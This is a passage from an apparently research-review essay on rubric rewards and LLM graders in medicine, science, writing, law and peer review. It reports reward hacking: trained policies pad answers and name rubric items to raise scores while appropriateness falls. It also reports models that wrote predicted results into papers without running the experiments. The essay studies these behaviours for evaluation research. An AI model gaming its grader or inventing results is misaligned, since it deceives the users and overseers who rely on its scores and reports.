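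The researchers' own method, ProRubric, rewrites each group of criteria as a short description and adds a failure clause naming something that voids the whole group. In one training example, a patient has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turns the original rubric's 32 criteria into four groups covering the emergency, possible causes, expected tests and clear communication. The emergency group fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent. ProRubric's average was barely above that of the plain holistic score, so most of the benefit in medicine didn't depend on the rewriting.

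Length explains less of the loss than it might seem to. When the researchers halved the maximum length, answers became 42% shorter, but appropriateness rose by only 1.1 points. The holistic version's answers were almost as long as those from the weighted sum, yet they scored 10.7 points higher. Moderate shortening therefore helped little, but even the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen to a policy kept to about 3,000 characters.

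Tripling the weight of critical criteria did not help either. The researchers take this as evidence that the problem is adding up verdicts rather than the particular weights. The feverish baby example suggests instead that the increase was too small, because tripling the triage weights there still leaves B ahead by 11 points to 10. A larger increase might have worked, or it might have made the training signal depend too much on a few verdicts.

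The main pattern also appeared in a model twice the size, with 8 billion parameters. It scored 62.5 for appropriateness before training, 29.5 when trained on the weighted sum, and 47.6 when trained on the holistic score instead.

### What each reward pays for

The researchers also checked the rewards without training anything. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how much the reward changed, in points out of 100:

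| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped | Holistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.7 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Paraphrase, keeping the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, an answer could lose its most important advice, gain the bare name of a test or condition, and score higher than before. This is direct evidence for the second premise of the charge, that graders credit features even when the substance is missing. However, it applies only to specific names, because vague mentions of the topic earned nothing.

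Grouping and holistic scoring removed most of the points gained by naming an item, but neither heavily penalised deleting the key advice. The deletion lowered the score by about as much as a harmless paraphrase raised it, whichever reward the researchers used. This may be because many of the untrained answers had already failed the relevant criteria, so the deletion could not lower their scores on those criteria any further.

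The needless test shows that the holistic grader does more than combine the verdicts on each criterion. No criterion prohibited such a test, so a grader that only combined those verdicts should have ignored it. Instead the holistic score fell by 4.5 points, presumably because the grader used its own sense of what a good answer looks like. Part of the holistic version's advantage may therefore come from considering things the rubric leaves out.

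Adding correct, relevant material that no criterion required raised the weighted sum by 22.7 points, about three times as much as merely naming an item. The training grader seems to have counted much of this material towards one criterion or another. Training on this reward would therefore encourage a policy to write more of almost anything relevant, which is consistent with the overstuffed answers that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

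### Limits of the medical result

DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated every policy trained with the new rewards as less appropriate than the untrained model, with ProRubric's policy 17.3 points lower. One reason is that ProRubric adds up the group scores, so a policy can still make up for failing one group by completing another. Its answers also remained more than three times as long as the untrained model's. When the training runs were repeated, appropriateness under the weighted sum fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and ended at 23.8. Under ProRubric it was still 50.3 at step 50 but ended at 35.3, so grouping slowed the decline but didn't prevent it.

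The simplest alternative, training the model to imitate RubricHub's example answers without reinforcement learning, did much better on appropriateness, raising it to 66.3. It also raised coverage to about the same level as ProRubric's. Each example answer had the highest rubric score of six candidates, so choosing answers with a rubric was compatible with high appropriateness, at least when the policy wasn't then trained to optimise the score. However, imitation lowered accuracy on a medical multiple-choice test by 5.7 points.

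The experiment is also less decisive about compensation than the comparison of 26.0 with 34.9 suggests. Another version of ProRubric gave partial credit within each group, which allows more compensation than an all-or-nothing rule. It scored 36.3 for appropriateness, almost the same as the strict version, and the researchers don't claim that strict grouping is better. In the successful versions, the grader judges several criteria together. With the weighted sum, it returned 20 or 30 separate verdicts in a single reply. The researchers didn't test a weighted sum with a separate reply for each criterion, so the lower score may come partly from inaccurate verdicts rather than from adding them up.

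The results depend heavily on which model grades the responses. The researchers compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro with physicians on HealthBench's own set of human verdicts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.62 with the physicians, close to the 0.65 that an average physician reached with the others. It did worse on complex responses, at 0.45 against the physicians' 0.57. GPT-5.6-luna, from another developer, ranked the main versions in roughly the same order but scored them all much lower. When Doubao-lite, from the same family as the training grader, did the grading, the weighted sum caused a much smaller fall, from 78.0 to 69.8, and the holistic version scored 77.8, about level with the untrained model. Doubao-lite could be lenient because it is related to the training grader, but its scores show that the size of the loss is uncertain.

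### Science, dialogue and writing

The researchers trained separate policies for three other kinds of task and evaluated all four on a more general measure. They used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to check whether an answer put the main request first, suited the user's situation, avoided repetition and unhelpful material, and separated supported claims from uncertain ones. Two language models also compared pairs of answers without seeing the training rubric. The table compares the policy trained on the weighted sum with the untrained model. Ties include cases where swapping the order of the answers changed a judge's choice.

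| Task | Change in the general measure | DeepSeek: preferred untrained / tie / trained | GPT-5.6-luna: preferred untrained / tie / trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | 136 / 93 / 71 | 229 / 55 / 16 |
| Science | −11.2 | 3 / 35 / 262 | 151 / 134 / 15 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 45 / 117 / 138 | 81 / 114 / 99 |
| Writing | +16.0 | 0 / 8 / 292 | 4 / 30 / 266 |

Medicine is the only task in which training on the weighted sum made the answers worse according to the general measure and both judges. In science, the two judges disagreed almost completely. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less focused. DeepSeek judged the extra content worth the length, while GPT-5.6-luna did not. Yet DeepSeek marked the same answers down when it scored repetition and unhelpful material as a separate criterion. A grader can therefore favour an answer as a whole and still fail it on one criterion.

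Changing only how the criteria were added up also helped little in science. Grouping the original criteria recovered 2.6 points, and the holistic score recovered between 0.5 and 3.2, depending on the run. ProRubric recovered 7.5 on average, so the wording of the groups seems to matter in science. Many science criteria require a derivation or a particular result, which a policy can't supply just by naming it. Naming an item left the science reward unchanged in 195 of 300 tests.

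The writing results are the hardest to reconcile with the claim that adding up criteria produces worse texts. The weighted sum improved the general measure by 16.0 points, and both judges preferred the trained policy in almost every pair. Naming an item raised the writing reward by only 1.3 points, which could be chance. The researchers don't know why writing differs, but they suggest that these policies may work new material into the text instead of adding it at the end. No people compared the texts, and language models may share preferences in prose that human readers don't have.

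### Adding up criteria or leaving some out

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute a similar reversal in medicine to what the rubrics leave out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* mainly emphasises the adding up of criteria. In a test of both explanations within the same experiment, the researchers added one criterion to every medical rubric: the answer should respond to the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking.

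| Reward | Without the extra criterion | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| One holistic score | 36.7 | 44.1 |

The extra criterion raised appropriateness by 8.2 points under the weighted sum, nearly as much as grouping the original criteria did. Combining it with the holistic score recovered 18.1 of the 28.1 points that the weighted sum had lost. This combined effect is close to the total of the individual effects, so the two changes seem to address largely separate problems.

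Compensation explains why a policy can neglect a difficult criterion and make up the points elsewhere. Omitted criteria explain why it is not penalised for a needless test or a referral buried under other advice. Neither explains the remaining 10 points, some of which may come from lenient grading, the other failure that Mahmoud and colleagues found. On the physicians' criteria, Doubao-lite gave credit where DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not in 27.5% of verdicts on the untrained model's answers and about 45% of verdicts on the trained policy's.

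The extra criterion is a generous test of the omission explanation because, as the researchers acknowledge, it asks for nearly what the physicians' criteria measure. It also mainly penalised added material. The training grader marked it unmet in 54.0% of the untrained answers. Adding terms from the rubric raised that to 81.7%, but deleting the key sentence raised it only to 57.1%. A reward could therefore include this criterion and still barely penalise an answer for leaving out the most important advice.

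### Which format agrees better with human scores

Other studies compare graders' scores with people's on existing texts, without training a policy.

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, used five answers to each of 50 instructions. Three experts had rated every answer from 1 to 5 and given yes-or-no verdicts on individual requirements. The researchers asked GPT-4o to do the same and measured its agreement with the experts using Kendall's tau, which compares how two sets of scores order each pair of answers. Tau is 1 if the orders match completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

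GPT-4o's holistic ratings had an agreement of 0.536 with the experts' holistic ratings. When it judged each requirement in a separate call, the share of requirements it marked as met had an agreement of 0.464 with the experts' share. When it judged them all in one call, agreement dropped to 0.167 because it tended to answer yes to everything. Llama 3.1 showed the same pattern, with 0.470, 0.445 and 0.166 respectively. When a model grades many criteria at once, one verdict can evidently influence the next, much like the halo effect in human markers.

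The design of the medical experiment therefore matters more, because its training grader also judged all the criteria at once. But GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 are old models, and newer graders may be much better at preventing their verdict on one criterion from influencing the others.

Huynh and colleagues found that neither holistic grading nor grading by separate criteria consistently agreed better with human markers on school essays. On one essay question, GPT-4o's agreement was 0.437 when it graded holistically and between 0.362 and 0.497 on the separately graded criteria. On another, its holistic agreement was 0.695, higher than on any separate criterion. The holistic instructions originally included 10 to 18 sample essays, while the instructions for separate criteria had none. Adding three samples and more context to the criteria instructions improved GPT-4o's agreement on every criterion,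 so a comparison of formats can easily become a comparison of how much help each grader received.

A larger study seems to favour holistic scoring more clearly, though the gap it found may have little to do with the format. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested five open models on nearly 40,000 essays. On a chance-corrected scale that penalises large differences more than small ones, the models' best agreement was 0.601 for holistic scores. For analytic scores, it was 0.321 on a set of essays with six criteria and 0.414 on a set with three. The holistic scores were for essays by American schoolchildren and the analytic scores were for essays by people learning English. The rubrics and score ranges also differed.

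Comparing results within each set of essays is more useful. Giving the best model the full rubric instead of a short instruction raised holistic agreement from 0.533 to 0.601. On the six-criterion essays, replacing a list of criterion names with full descriptions lowered agreement from 0.321 to 0.235. A detailed rubric can therefore help when a grader gives one overall score but hurt when it has to give many separate scores. The models also graded grammar and conventions more harshly than people did, which is not what one would expect if surface features easily raised their scores.

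Analytic grading looks much better in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used 631 German answers to economics and medicine tasks, which two to five people had marked on a total of 103 criteria. They tried 523 versions of the grading instructions across 15 open models. Replacing one human marker with the best combination of model and instructions maintained or improved agreement among the markers for 91 of the 103 criteria.

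That is strong evidence that a model can replace one marker on a specific criterion, but picking the best of so many configurations gives a more flattering result than choosing one in advance. It is also easy to keep agreement at the same level on a criterion where people disagree with one another. The finding concerns each criterion separately, so it doesn't establish that the combined scores would put the answers in the right order.

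### When completeness matters

Studies may disagree partly because they use different standards for a good answer. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) had model graders decide whether a reference answer fully supported, partly supported or did not support another answer. A correct but incomplete answer was supposed to count as partly supported. One grader split the answer into claims and checked each against the reference. Another judged the answer as a whole using a short rubric.

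On ASQA, a set of questions whose full answers have several parts, the holistic grader was 7.25 to 15.5 percentage points more accurate than checking claims one by one, depending on the model. Checking individual claims worked badly because every claim in an incomplete answer can be true. GPT-4.1 identified only 16% of the incomplete answers with this method. The holistic grader's advantage disappeared on questions about common misconceptions, where the task was to notice false claims rather than missing ones.

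Breaking the task into parts can make graders more accurate. When Zhang had graders break up the reference and look for each piece in the answer, accuracy on ASQA was 12.5 to 21.25 points higher than with the holistic rubric. A rubric of presence criteria works in a similar way, since it lists what the answer should contain. This strength of scoring by criteria is easy to overlook in discussions of padding.

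But the result depends on requiring answers to include everything in the reference. The incomplete answers were artificial, each consisting of half the reference's list of answers. Zhang also labelled 60 answers and accepted nine that were originally labelled incomplete. One gave the date on which the United States ratified the 13th Amendment but not the date on which Congress passed it. By Zhang's labels, the graders that checked for every piece of the reference became the least accurate of the three kinds. The sample is tiny and comes from one person, but it shows how a grader can measure completeness very well and still reject an answer that a reader would find sufficient.

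### Correct verdicts, wrong ranking

High agreement on individual criteria is common. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a small model grader and two of the researchers agreed on 89.3% of 664 yes-or-no verdicts. A score built from such verdicts is not necessarily about 89% right.

When two answers have close scores, grading errors can easily put them in the wrong order. Suppose one answer truly meets 14 of 20 equal criteria and another meets 13, and a grader gets each verdict right 90% of the time, with independent errors. The grader will rank the two answers correctly about 57% of the time, tie them 19% of the time, and reverse them 24% of the time. Errors that consistently favour one kind of answer can distort rankings more. Suppose a padded answer truly meets six of ten criteria and a concise one meets seven. If the grader wrongly credits the padded answer with one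 criterion and wrongly denies the concise answer one, it is still right on 90% of the criteria for each, but the padded answer now scores one point higher.

More accurate verdicts would fix those problems, but not compensation or a missing criterion. In the baby's fever example, B ranked first on the sum even though every verdict was correct.

People's overall judgements can differ from the sum of their own verdicts on individual criteria. In Huynh and colleagues' data, three experts gave both holistic ratings and yes-or-no verdicts on the instruction-following answers, but the rankings produced by the two formats agreed at only about 0.53 to 0.55. Differences in taste between groups of readers can't explain this, since the same experts gave both. The share of requirements met gives each requirement equal weight, which the experts presumably did not do when rating answers as a whole.

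Agreement also tends to be lower when graders choose between whole answers. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), the best model grader matched the experts' majority preference 75.3% of the time, or 0.44 on a chance-corrected scale. The small grader's 89.3% on single verdicts corresponds to 0.76 on the same kind of scale. The tasks and graders differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. Clearer criteria may not close such a gap. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that rewording rubrics for clarity brought model graders closer to one another but not to people.

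Lawyers came much closer to the intended ranking of legal answers when they compared pairs than when they scored with rubrics. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), language models answered 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, and practising attorneys either scored the answers with rubrics or chose the better of two. On a scale where 1 means the intended order and 0 means no relation to it, the choices between pairs averaged 0.908 and the rubric scores 0.150. A review, *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026), reports that a GPT-5.4 grader also followed the attorneys' order better when it compared pairs than when it used the rubric.

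This is some of the best evidence for the fourth premise of the charge, that competent readers who judge the whole text would rank texts differently. However, it does not address formulaic writing in particular, and the "right" order is the one the researchers intended when they produced the answers. If the levels differed in some obvious way, such as overall polish, readers comparing answers directly could have noticed it, while a rubric about legal content might not have measured it.

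The attorneys' task also differed in two ways: they judged whole answers instead of separate criteria, and they saw two answers side by side instead of one at a time. Seeing both may account for much of the advantage, because it is easier to say which of two memos is better than to mark either one consistently. Chen and colleagues describe a training system that draws its criteria from the differences between two answers, and tests suggested that its gains came from the comparison rather than the content of the rubric. But the same legal review cites a study of US exams in which a model that used the rubric to compare answers performed only as well as one that used it to score each answer separately.

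## Where model graders and human readers disagree

Practising attorneys are obvious judges of a legal answer, but it is less clear who should judge a story or an essay. The fourth premise of the charge, about how competent readers would rank the texts, may hold for some groups of readers but not others.

### Experts and lay readers

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compared how two groups of readers judged the same texts. Twenty-eight writers, nearly all from leading American creative writing programmes, imitated 50 acclaimed authors in excerpts of 200 to 450 words, with three writers imitating each author. For each excerpt, the writer received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and a summary of the content required. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed the same instructions, which gave 150 pairs of one human and one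 machine excerpt.

For 30 of the authors, all living, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on each author's complete works, leaving out the passage the model would have to imitate. This gave another 90 pairs.

The 28 writers then acted as expert judges but never judged their own work. The lay judges were 131 college-educated people from the United States and Britain. Three experts and five lay judges compared each pair without knowing where the excerpts came from, and the majority decided. Both groups judged the quality of the writing and, with the original passage in view, how closely each excerpt matched the author's style.

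| Machine text and question | Experts chose the human text | Lay readers chose the human text |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, quality | 82.7% | 44.0% |
| Prompted models, style | 72.0% | 52.7% |
| Fine-tuned model, quality | 37.8% | 31.1% |
| Fine-tuned model, style | 18.9% | 20.0% |

Experts strongly preferred human writing to the prompted models' writing, but lay readers did not. Lay readers chose the human text in 44.0% of 150 pairs. Chakrabarty and Dhillon describe this as a consistent preference for the machine text, but if lay readers were evenly split, a result at least this far from 50% would occur about one time in six. Lay readers also barely agreed with one another, with chance-corrected agreement between 0.07 and 0.22, compared with 0.41 to 0.67 for experts judging quality. Opposite preferences among lay readers may therefore have cancelled out.

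The two groups also gave different reasons. Lay readers tended to praise an excerpt for being organised, easy to follow or flowing well. One complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for long sentences. Experts wrote more and quoted particular lines more often. They discussed the narrator's point of view, the choice of images and whether the prose explained too much. Two experts separately objected to an imitation of Annie Ernaux that spelled out the narrator's unease among rich people. Both preferred the version in which she watches a girl eat and remarks that she hadn't known at the time what yogurt was.

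Some of the experts' objections resemble the complaint about formulaic text. One expert criticised an excerpt for platitudes such as "It is one thing to know something and another thing to live it", which would fit almost any subject. But the lay readers' reasons can be good ones in other settings. Medical advice, for example, should be easy to follow, so a grader that shares this taste may be a poor judge of fiction but a reasonable judge of chatbot answers.

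Experts preferred GPT-4o's excerpts to the human writers' in 12% of comparisons when the model was prompted and in about 62% after it was fine-tuned, so they were not rejecting text simply because a machine wrote it. Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that fine-tuning removed the clichés and ornate language that the experts had disliked. It also gave the model more of each author's writing to learn from, on average 583 times as many tokens as the prompt, while the human writers had only the 20 samples and whatever they already knew. The fine-tuned excerpts still follow a pattern, but the pattern is specific to one author and would not suit every prompt.

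Expert readers may also favour certain conventions. The judges had similar training to the writers they judged, and one compared the "homogenizing voice of AI" to the effect of American writing programmes. Agreement among experts shows a shared standard, which could include the conventions of those programmes as well as quality.

### Human texts against machine texts

No model grader took part in that experiment. In three other studies, both people and models judged texts written by humans and by machines. *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used literature reviews, *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used research papers, and *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) used short stories.

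| Texts | People | Model grader |
|---|---|---|
| Literature reviews | Ranked human drafts first of ten sources | Ranked human drafts eighth of ten |
| Research papers | Preferred the human paper in 56.7% of verdicts and the machine paper in 33.3% | Scored the human paper higher in 26% of pairs and the machine paper in 66% |
| Short stories (creativity, out of 5) | Human 3.16, machine 3.27 | Human 4.90, machine 5.00 |

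Work on expert-aligned rubrics reports a similar tendency, with standard judging favouring model text in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases.

Model graders and human readers disagreed most sharply about the literature reviews. Zhao and colleagues recruited 105 people who had written AI papers and matched them to topics they knew. These experts compared two anonymous drafts at a time on coverage, support for claims, structure, research suggestions and overall usefulness. The researchers converted about 3,000 judgements into ratings on the Elo scale used in chess. As with reward-model scores, only the gap between two ratings matters. On the usual Elo scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one that the higher-rated side is preferred.

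Human readers rated human drafts at 1,669 for overall usefulness and the best AI system, GPT-5.2, at 1,449. With that lead, a human draft would be expected to beat a GPT-5.2 draft about 78% of the time. When Qwen3-235B judged 500 of the comparisons, human drafts got 310 and GPT-5.2 got 2,490, so a human draft would be expected to almost never win.

Yet Qwen agreed closely with the experts except on the human drafts. Zhao and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.467 between the experts' and Qwen's overall rankings. Their published ratings give 0.64, which rises to 0.97 without the human drafts. The two rankings of the nine AI systems differ only by two swaps between neighbours. A developer who tested Qwen only on machine drafts would have concluded that it was an excellent grader.

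The experts had more detailed instructions than Qwen. Their guidelines warned them not to give too much weight to fluent prose or accept generic statements about future work, and included good and bad examples. Qwen's prompt asked the same five questions, one of which mentioned going beyond "generic summaries", but gave no examples or separate warnings, so some of the disagreement may come from the prompt. Pairs of experts agreed on 86.1% of overall verdicts but only 55.6% of verdicts about research suggestions, so disagreeing with the experts on that question is much weaker evidence that a grader is wrong.

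In one published comparison, an expert judged two reviews of the brain's dopamine system and preferred the first one's structure but the second review overall. The expert complained that the first never explained that no unified account of the dopamine circuit exists. A reader without specialist knowledge could easily have missed that omission in a well-organised draft.

### When small preferences change decisions

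Li and colleagues collected 100 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and had DeepSeek models write papers from the same keywords. A review system built on DeepSeek-R1 then acted as the reviewers and the area chair. It gave the machine papers an average of 6.21 out of 10 and the human papers 5.94. Because the acceptance threshold was 6, this small gap led the system to accept 78% of the machine papers and 49% of the human ones.

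To save time, the models had written predicted results into their papers instead of running the experiments. Such papers have no value as evidence, however well written they are. A reviewer who sees only the finished PDF may be unable to tell that the experiments were never run, so the fault lies more in the review setup than in how the model grader judges prose.

The evidence that people disagree with the review system is weaker. Li and colleagues asked annotators to compare only the 15 pairs whose scores differed most. The percentages match 17 verdicts for the human paper and 10 for the machine paper out of 30, a lead that chance could easily produce. This selection also makes the system look worse than it would on typical pairs. The result is decent evidence that people did not share the system's strong preference in these cases, but not that they generally hold the opposite one.

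The story experiment has the opposite problem, because the model's scores were all so high. Tutone and colleagues took 100 stories from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum and had five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, write 20 each. Then 115 people rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities. They scored the machine stories significantly higher for authenticity and elaboration, with no clear difference on the other nine. The model grader, Llama 3.3, scored the machine stories higher on all 11. It gave every machine story full marks for effectiveness, elaboration, fluency, originality, value and creativity.

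On overall creativity, however, the grader put the machine stories only 0.10 points ahead, and the human readers put them 0.11 ahead. The grader's difference was statistically clear because its scores hardly varied. The more telling gaps are in other qualities:

| Quality | People: human text | People: machine text | Llama: human text | Llama: machine text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
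| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |

The wording of the scale may have encouraged high marks. The prompt told Llama to give 5 for "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence" of a quality and 1 for no evidence. This resembles a presence criterion, because a mostly conventional story could earn a high mark for originality by containing one clearly original idea. The human readers' scale ran from poor to excellent.

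Llama was also poor at ranking the human stories. On a scale where 1 means the same order as people's and 0 means no relation, it scored 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. But each story had only about two human ratings, too few to measure surprise reliably, so even a very good grader would have scored poorly against them.

The stories were available in English and Italian, and over 90% of the readers were native Italian speakers. Gemini had translated the human stories, which could have removed some of the differences between human and machine prose. The human authors were also forum users, not professionals, so the near tie does not contradict the creative writers' strong preference for their colleagues' work.

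### A legal examination

Official examinations set a stricter standard because a committee must decide whether an answer is good enough to pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik on the examination for members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The examination has 50 multiple-choice questions, followed by a two-hour written case analysis.

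The models did satisfactorily on the questions, but the official examining committee failed all of them on the written part. Model graders often disagreed with the committee. Karp and colleagues list invented material, wrong citations of the law and weak arguments among the main limitations. A judgment can have all the conventional parts and still fail because it rests on the wrong provision.

The result shows why agreement on average may not be enough. Karp and colleagues say that law calls for answers that are "always correct", but a grader can correlate well with examiners and still pass someone who should fail. Three candidates are too few to estimate how often model graders go wrong, and the result does not establish that the graders were responding to form.

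### Pattern, family or predictability

At least three causes could lead a grader to rank machine text higher. The grader may reward a pattern that is common in machine writing, such as a confident overview under clear headings, whoever wrote it. It may favour text from its own model family, or it may give higher marks to text it can easily predict. The complaint about formulaic outputs concerns the first cause, although predictable text will often be formulaic too.

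To test for a preference for one's own family, researchers can have two models grade each other's texts as well as their own. If $s_{A,B}$ is the average score that grader A gives to texts by model B, the preference is

$$(s_{A,A} - s_{A,B}) - (s_{B,A} - s_{B,B})$$

Suppose grader A gives its own texts 8 and B's texts 6, while grader B gives both 7. A favours its own texts by 2 points and B favours its own by 0, so the total is 2. If A's texts were better and both graders recognised this equally, the two differences would cancel out. The formula cannot detect a preference for machine text that both graders share, so the test also needs human texts and human readers.

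Models' preference for output from their own family cannot be the main explanation for these results, although Li and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models prefer their own answers. None of the stories came from a Llama model, yet Tutone and colleagues call Llama's scores a "self-preference bias". In the study of research papers, reviewers built on GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini also favoured DeepSeek's papers. The literature reviews that Qwen favoured most came from GPT-5.2.

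The literature reviews do show a small sign of family preference, however. Qwen's ranking differed from the experts' by two swaps, each of which moved a Qwen system up one place, once past Claude Opus 4.5 and once past OpenAI's research agent. The experts had rated the two systems in each pair almost equally, so this may be a coincidence. "Family" may also be too narrow a category, since models from different developers learn from much of the same text and sometimes from one another's outputs.

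The usual measure of predictability is perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a two-token text has probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means more predictable text.

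Tutone and colleagues measured how predictable each story was to Llama and compared this with the scores Llama gave. More predictable stories tended to score higher on all 11 qualities, even originality and novelty. The link was moderate for those two and weak for surprise and creativity.

The correlation across the whole collection does not show that predictability caused the high scores, because machine stories could be more predictable and also get nearly full marks for some other reason. Among the human stories, the predictable ones still tended to score higher. Among the machine stories, the relation was very weak and ran the other way, but nearly every score was at the maximum, so there was little variation to explain. Human readers also slightly preferred predictable stories, with a correlation of −0.23 between perplexity and effectiveness.

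Another approach is to change a text's style but keep its content. Li and colleagues had a language model rephrase human-written papers paragraph by paragraph. The average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 after the model had polished 40% of the text. The content was supposed to stay the same, so better ideas or results should not explain the rise. But polishing makes a paper more patterned, more predictable and more like a model's own writing all at once, so the experiment cannot separate these three explanations. Polishing may also make a paper clearer, which human reviewers might reward too.

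Li and colleagues also looked for the features that the review system was responding to. The machine papers were shorter and used a larger share of distinct words (0.43 against 0.26 in the human papers), which may be because short texts repeat words less. Human papers whose abstracts contained more words about bias, risk or limitations tended to score lower, while machine papers with more such words scored higher and kept a positive tone. The result for human papers resembles that of the reward models that marked down correct answers when they expressed doubt. A positive tone is a reusable pattern, even in a paper with no obvious template.

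An experiment that none of the three studies ran could separate the effect of a story's structure on graders' scores from the effect of its predictability. Researchers would write several versions of the same story, some keeping the structure but replacing common words with rarer ones, and others changing the structure but holding perplexity constant. Human readers would confirm that the versions were equally good, and graders from several model families would then score them.

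### Ornate nonsense

Christoph Heilig, a New Testament scholar who also writes about AI and storytelling, devised a test in which predictability plays less of a role. In results reported in March 2026, GPT models rated increasingly meaningless "literary" sentences above plain ones. In an invented example, the plain sentence might be "He walked home in the rain" and the literary one "Rain kept its ledger in the marrow of his walking," though it is hard to say what the second one means.

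A sentence like the second should be harder to predict than the first because its words rarely occur together. If the GPT models still preferred such sentences, they were more likely rewarding signs of literary writing, such as metaphor and unusual nouns, than predictability. A preference for text from their own model family could also contribute if a GPT model wrote the sentences or if they resembled GPT writing.

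| Evidence | Own family | Predictability | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutone and colleagues: Llama scores other families' stories | Cannot explain it | Possible | Possible |
| Zhao and colleagues: Qwen ranks literature reviews | At most a small part | Not measured | Possible |
| Li and colleagues: several models review DeepSeek papers | Cannot be the main cause | Not measured | Possible |
| Heilig: GPT models rate meaningless sentences | Possible | Unlikely | Likely |

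Ornate nonsense can follow a formula without repeating any phrases. A strange verb and a body part can be added to a sentence on any subject, but a count of repeated strings would miss this pattern if the wording changed each time. Ornate nonsense more clearly fails through surface compliance, as the BABEL generator's essays do.

Models can recognise some nonsense. When Sharma and colleagues reversed the meaning of statements on medical and general questions, rubric scores fell sharply. Graders may be more tolerant of nonsense in fiction because literary prose is often indirect, and obscure sentences are sometimes worth rereading.

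People can enjoy such prose too. In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment, the fine-tuned model imitated Marilynne Robinson with a sentence about a berry "stored in the vision and played upon by desire". A lay reader called it a beautiful image, and an expert preferred the same excerpt for its rhythm. The berry sentence makes more sense than the invented one about rain, but it is not easy to paraphrase. In a fair test of graders, experienced readers would therefore mark where a series of sentences stops making sense, and researchers would check whether the graders' scores fall there.

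### Where models and readers agree

In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 expert writers to read human and machine passages closely and mark expressions that were creative, or that did not make sense or did not work in context. The best language models were much better than chance at finding the creative expressions. They had more trouble finding the ones that did not work in context, which a grader would need to do to reject ornate nonsense. Even so, scores from the best model helped predict which texts expert writers preferred.

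Even among the quarter of expressions whose word sequences appeared least often elsewhere, the writers found only about one in ten creative. So a grader that favoured unpredictable text would not match expert taste either.

Models can also agree reasonably well with people when all the texts are human-written. Before using their review system on machine-written papers, Li and colleagues tested it on 100 ICLR submissions, half of which the conference had accepted. It predicted 73.7% of the decisions correctly, and its scores correlated with the human reviewers' scores at 0.50. LitBench's reward model, trained on forum votes, also partly matched other readers' preferences in stories.

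That makes a mixed set of human and machine texts the harder test. Human readers do not always favour the human text in such a set. For the Korean essays, readers using a rubric scored the models' work well above the students'. A grader that ranks machine text first is wrong only if the readers whose judgement matters would rank it lower.

More capable graders agree more closely with the experts. In the literature reviews, with the same kind of simple prompt, the correlation with the experts' overall ranking was 0.77 for GPT-5.4 and 0.81 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 0.47 for Qwen. A grader can reach correlations this high and still underrate the human drafts. If it put the nine AI systems in exactly the experts' order but ranked the human drafts sixth instead of first, its correlation would be 0.82.

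Showing a grader how experts had judged similar drafts also brought its rankings closer to theirs. Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen the experts' past comparisons of drafts with a similar topic or structure, along with research suggestions from human drafts, and its correlation with the experts rose from 0.47 to 0.79. The same number of randomly chosen examples raised it only to 0.63. Qwen could evidently apply much of the experts' standard once it had relevant examples, so an inability to tell the drafts apart doesn't fully explain its original ranking.

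## Whether better rubrics remove the preference

When Qwen3-235B was given experts' judgements of similar drafts, its ranking of literature reviews came much closer to theirs. That fits the usual defence of rubrics, that graders go wrong because their instructions are poor. On this view, grading with explicit criteria is already less swayed by surface features than a reward model's single score, and people can rewrite a rubric that rewards the wrong thing.

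### Checklists and reward models

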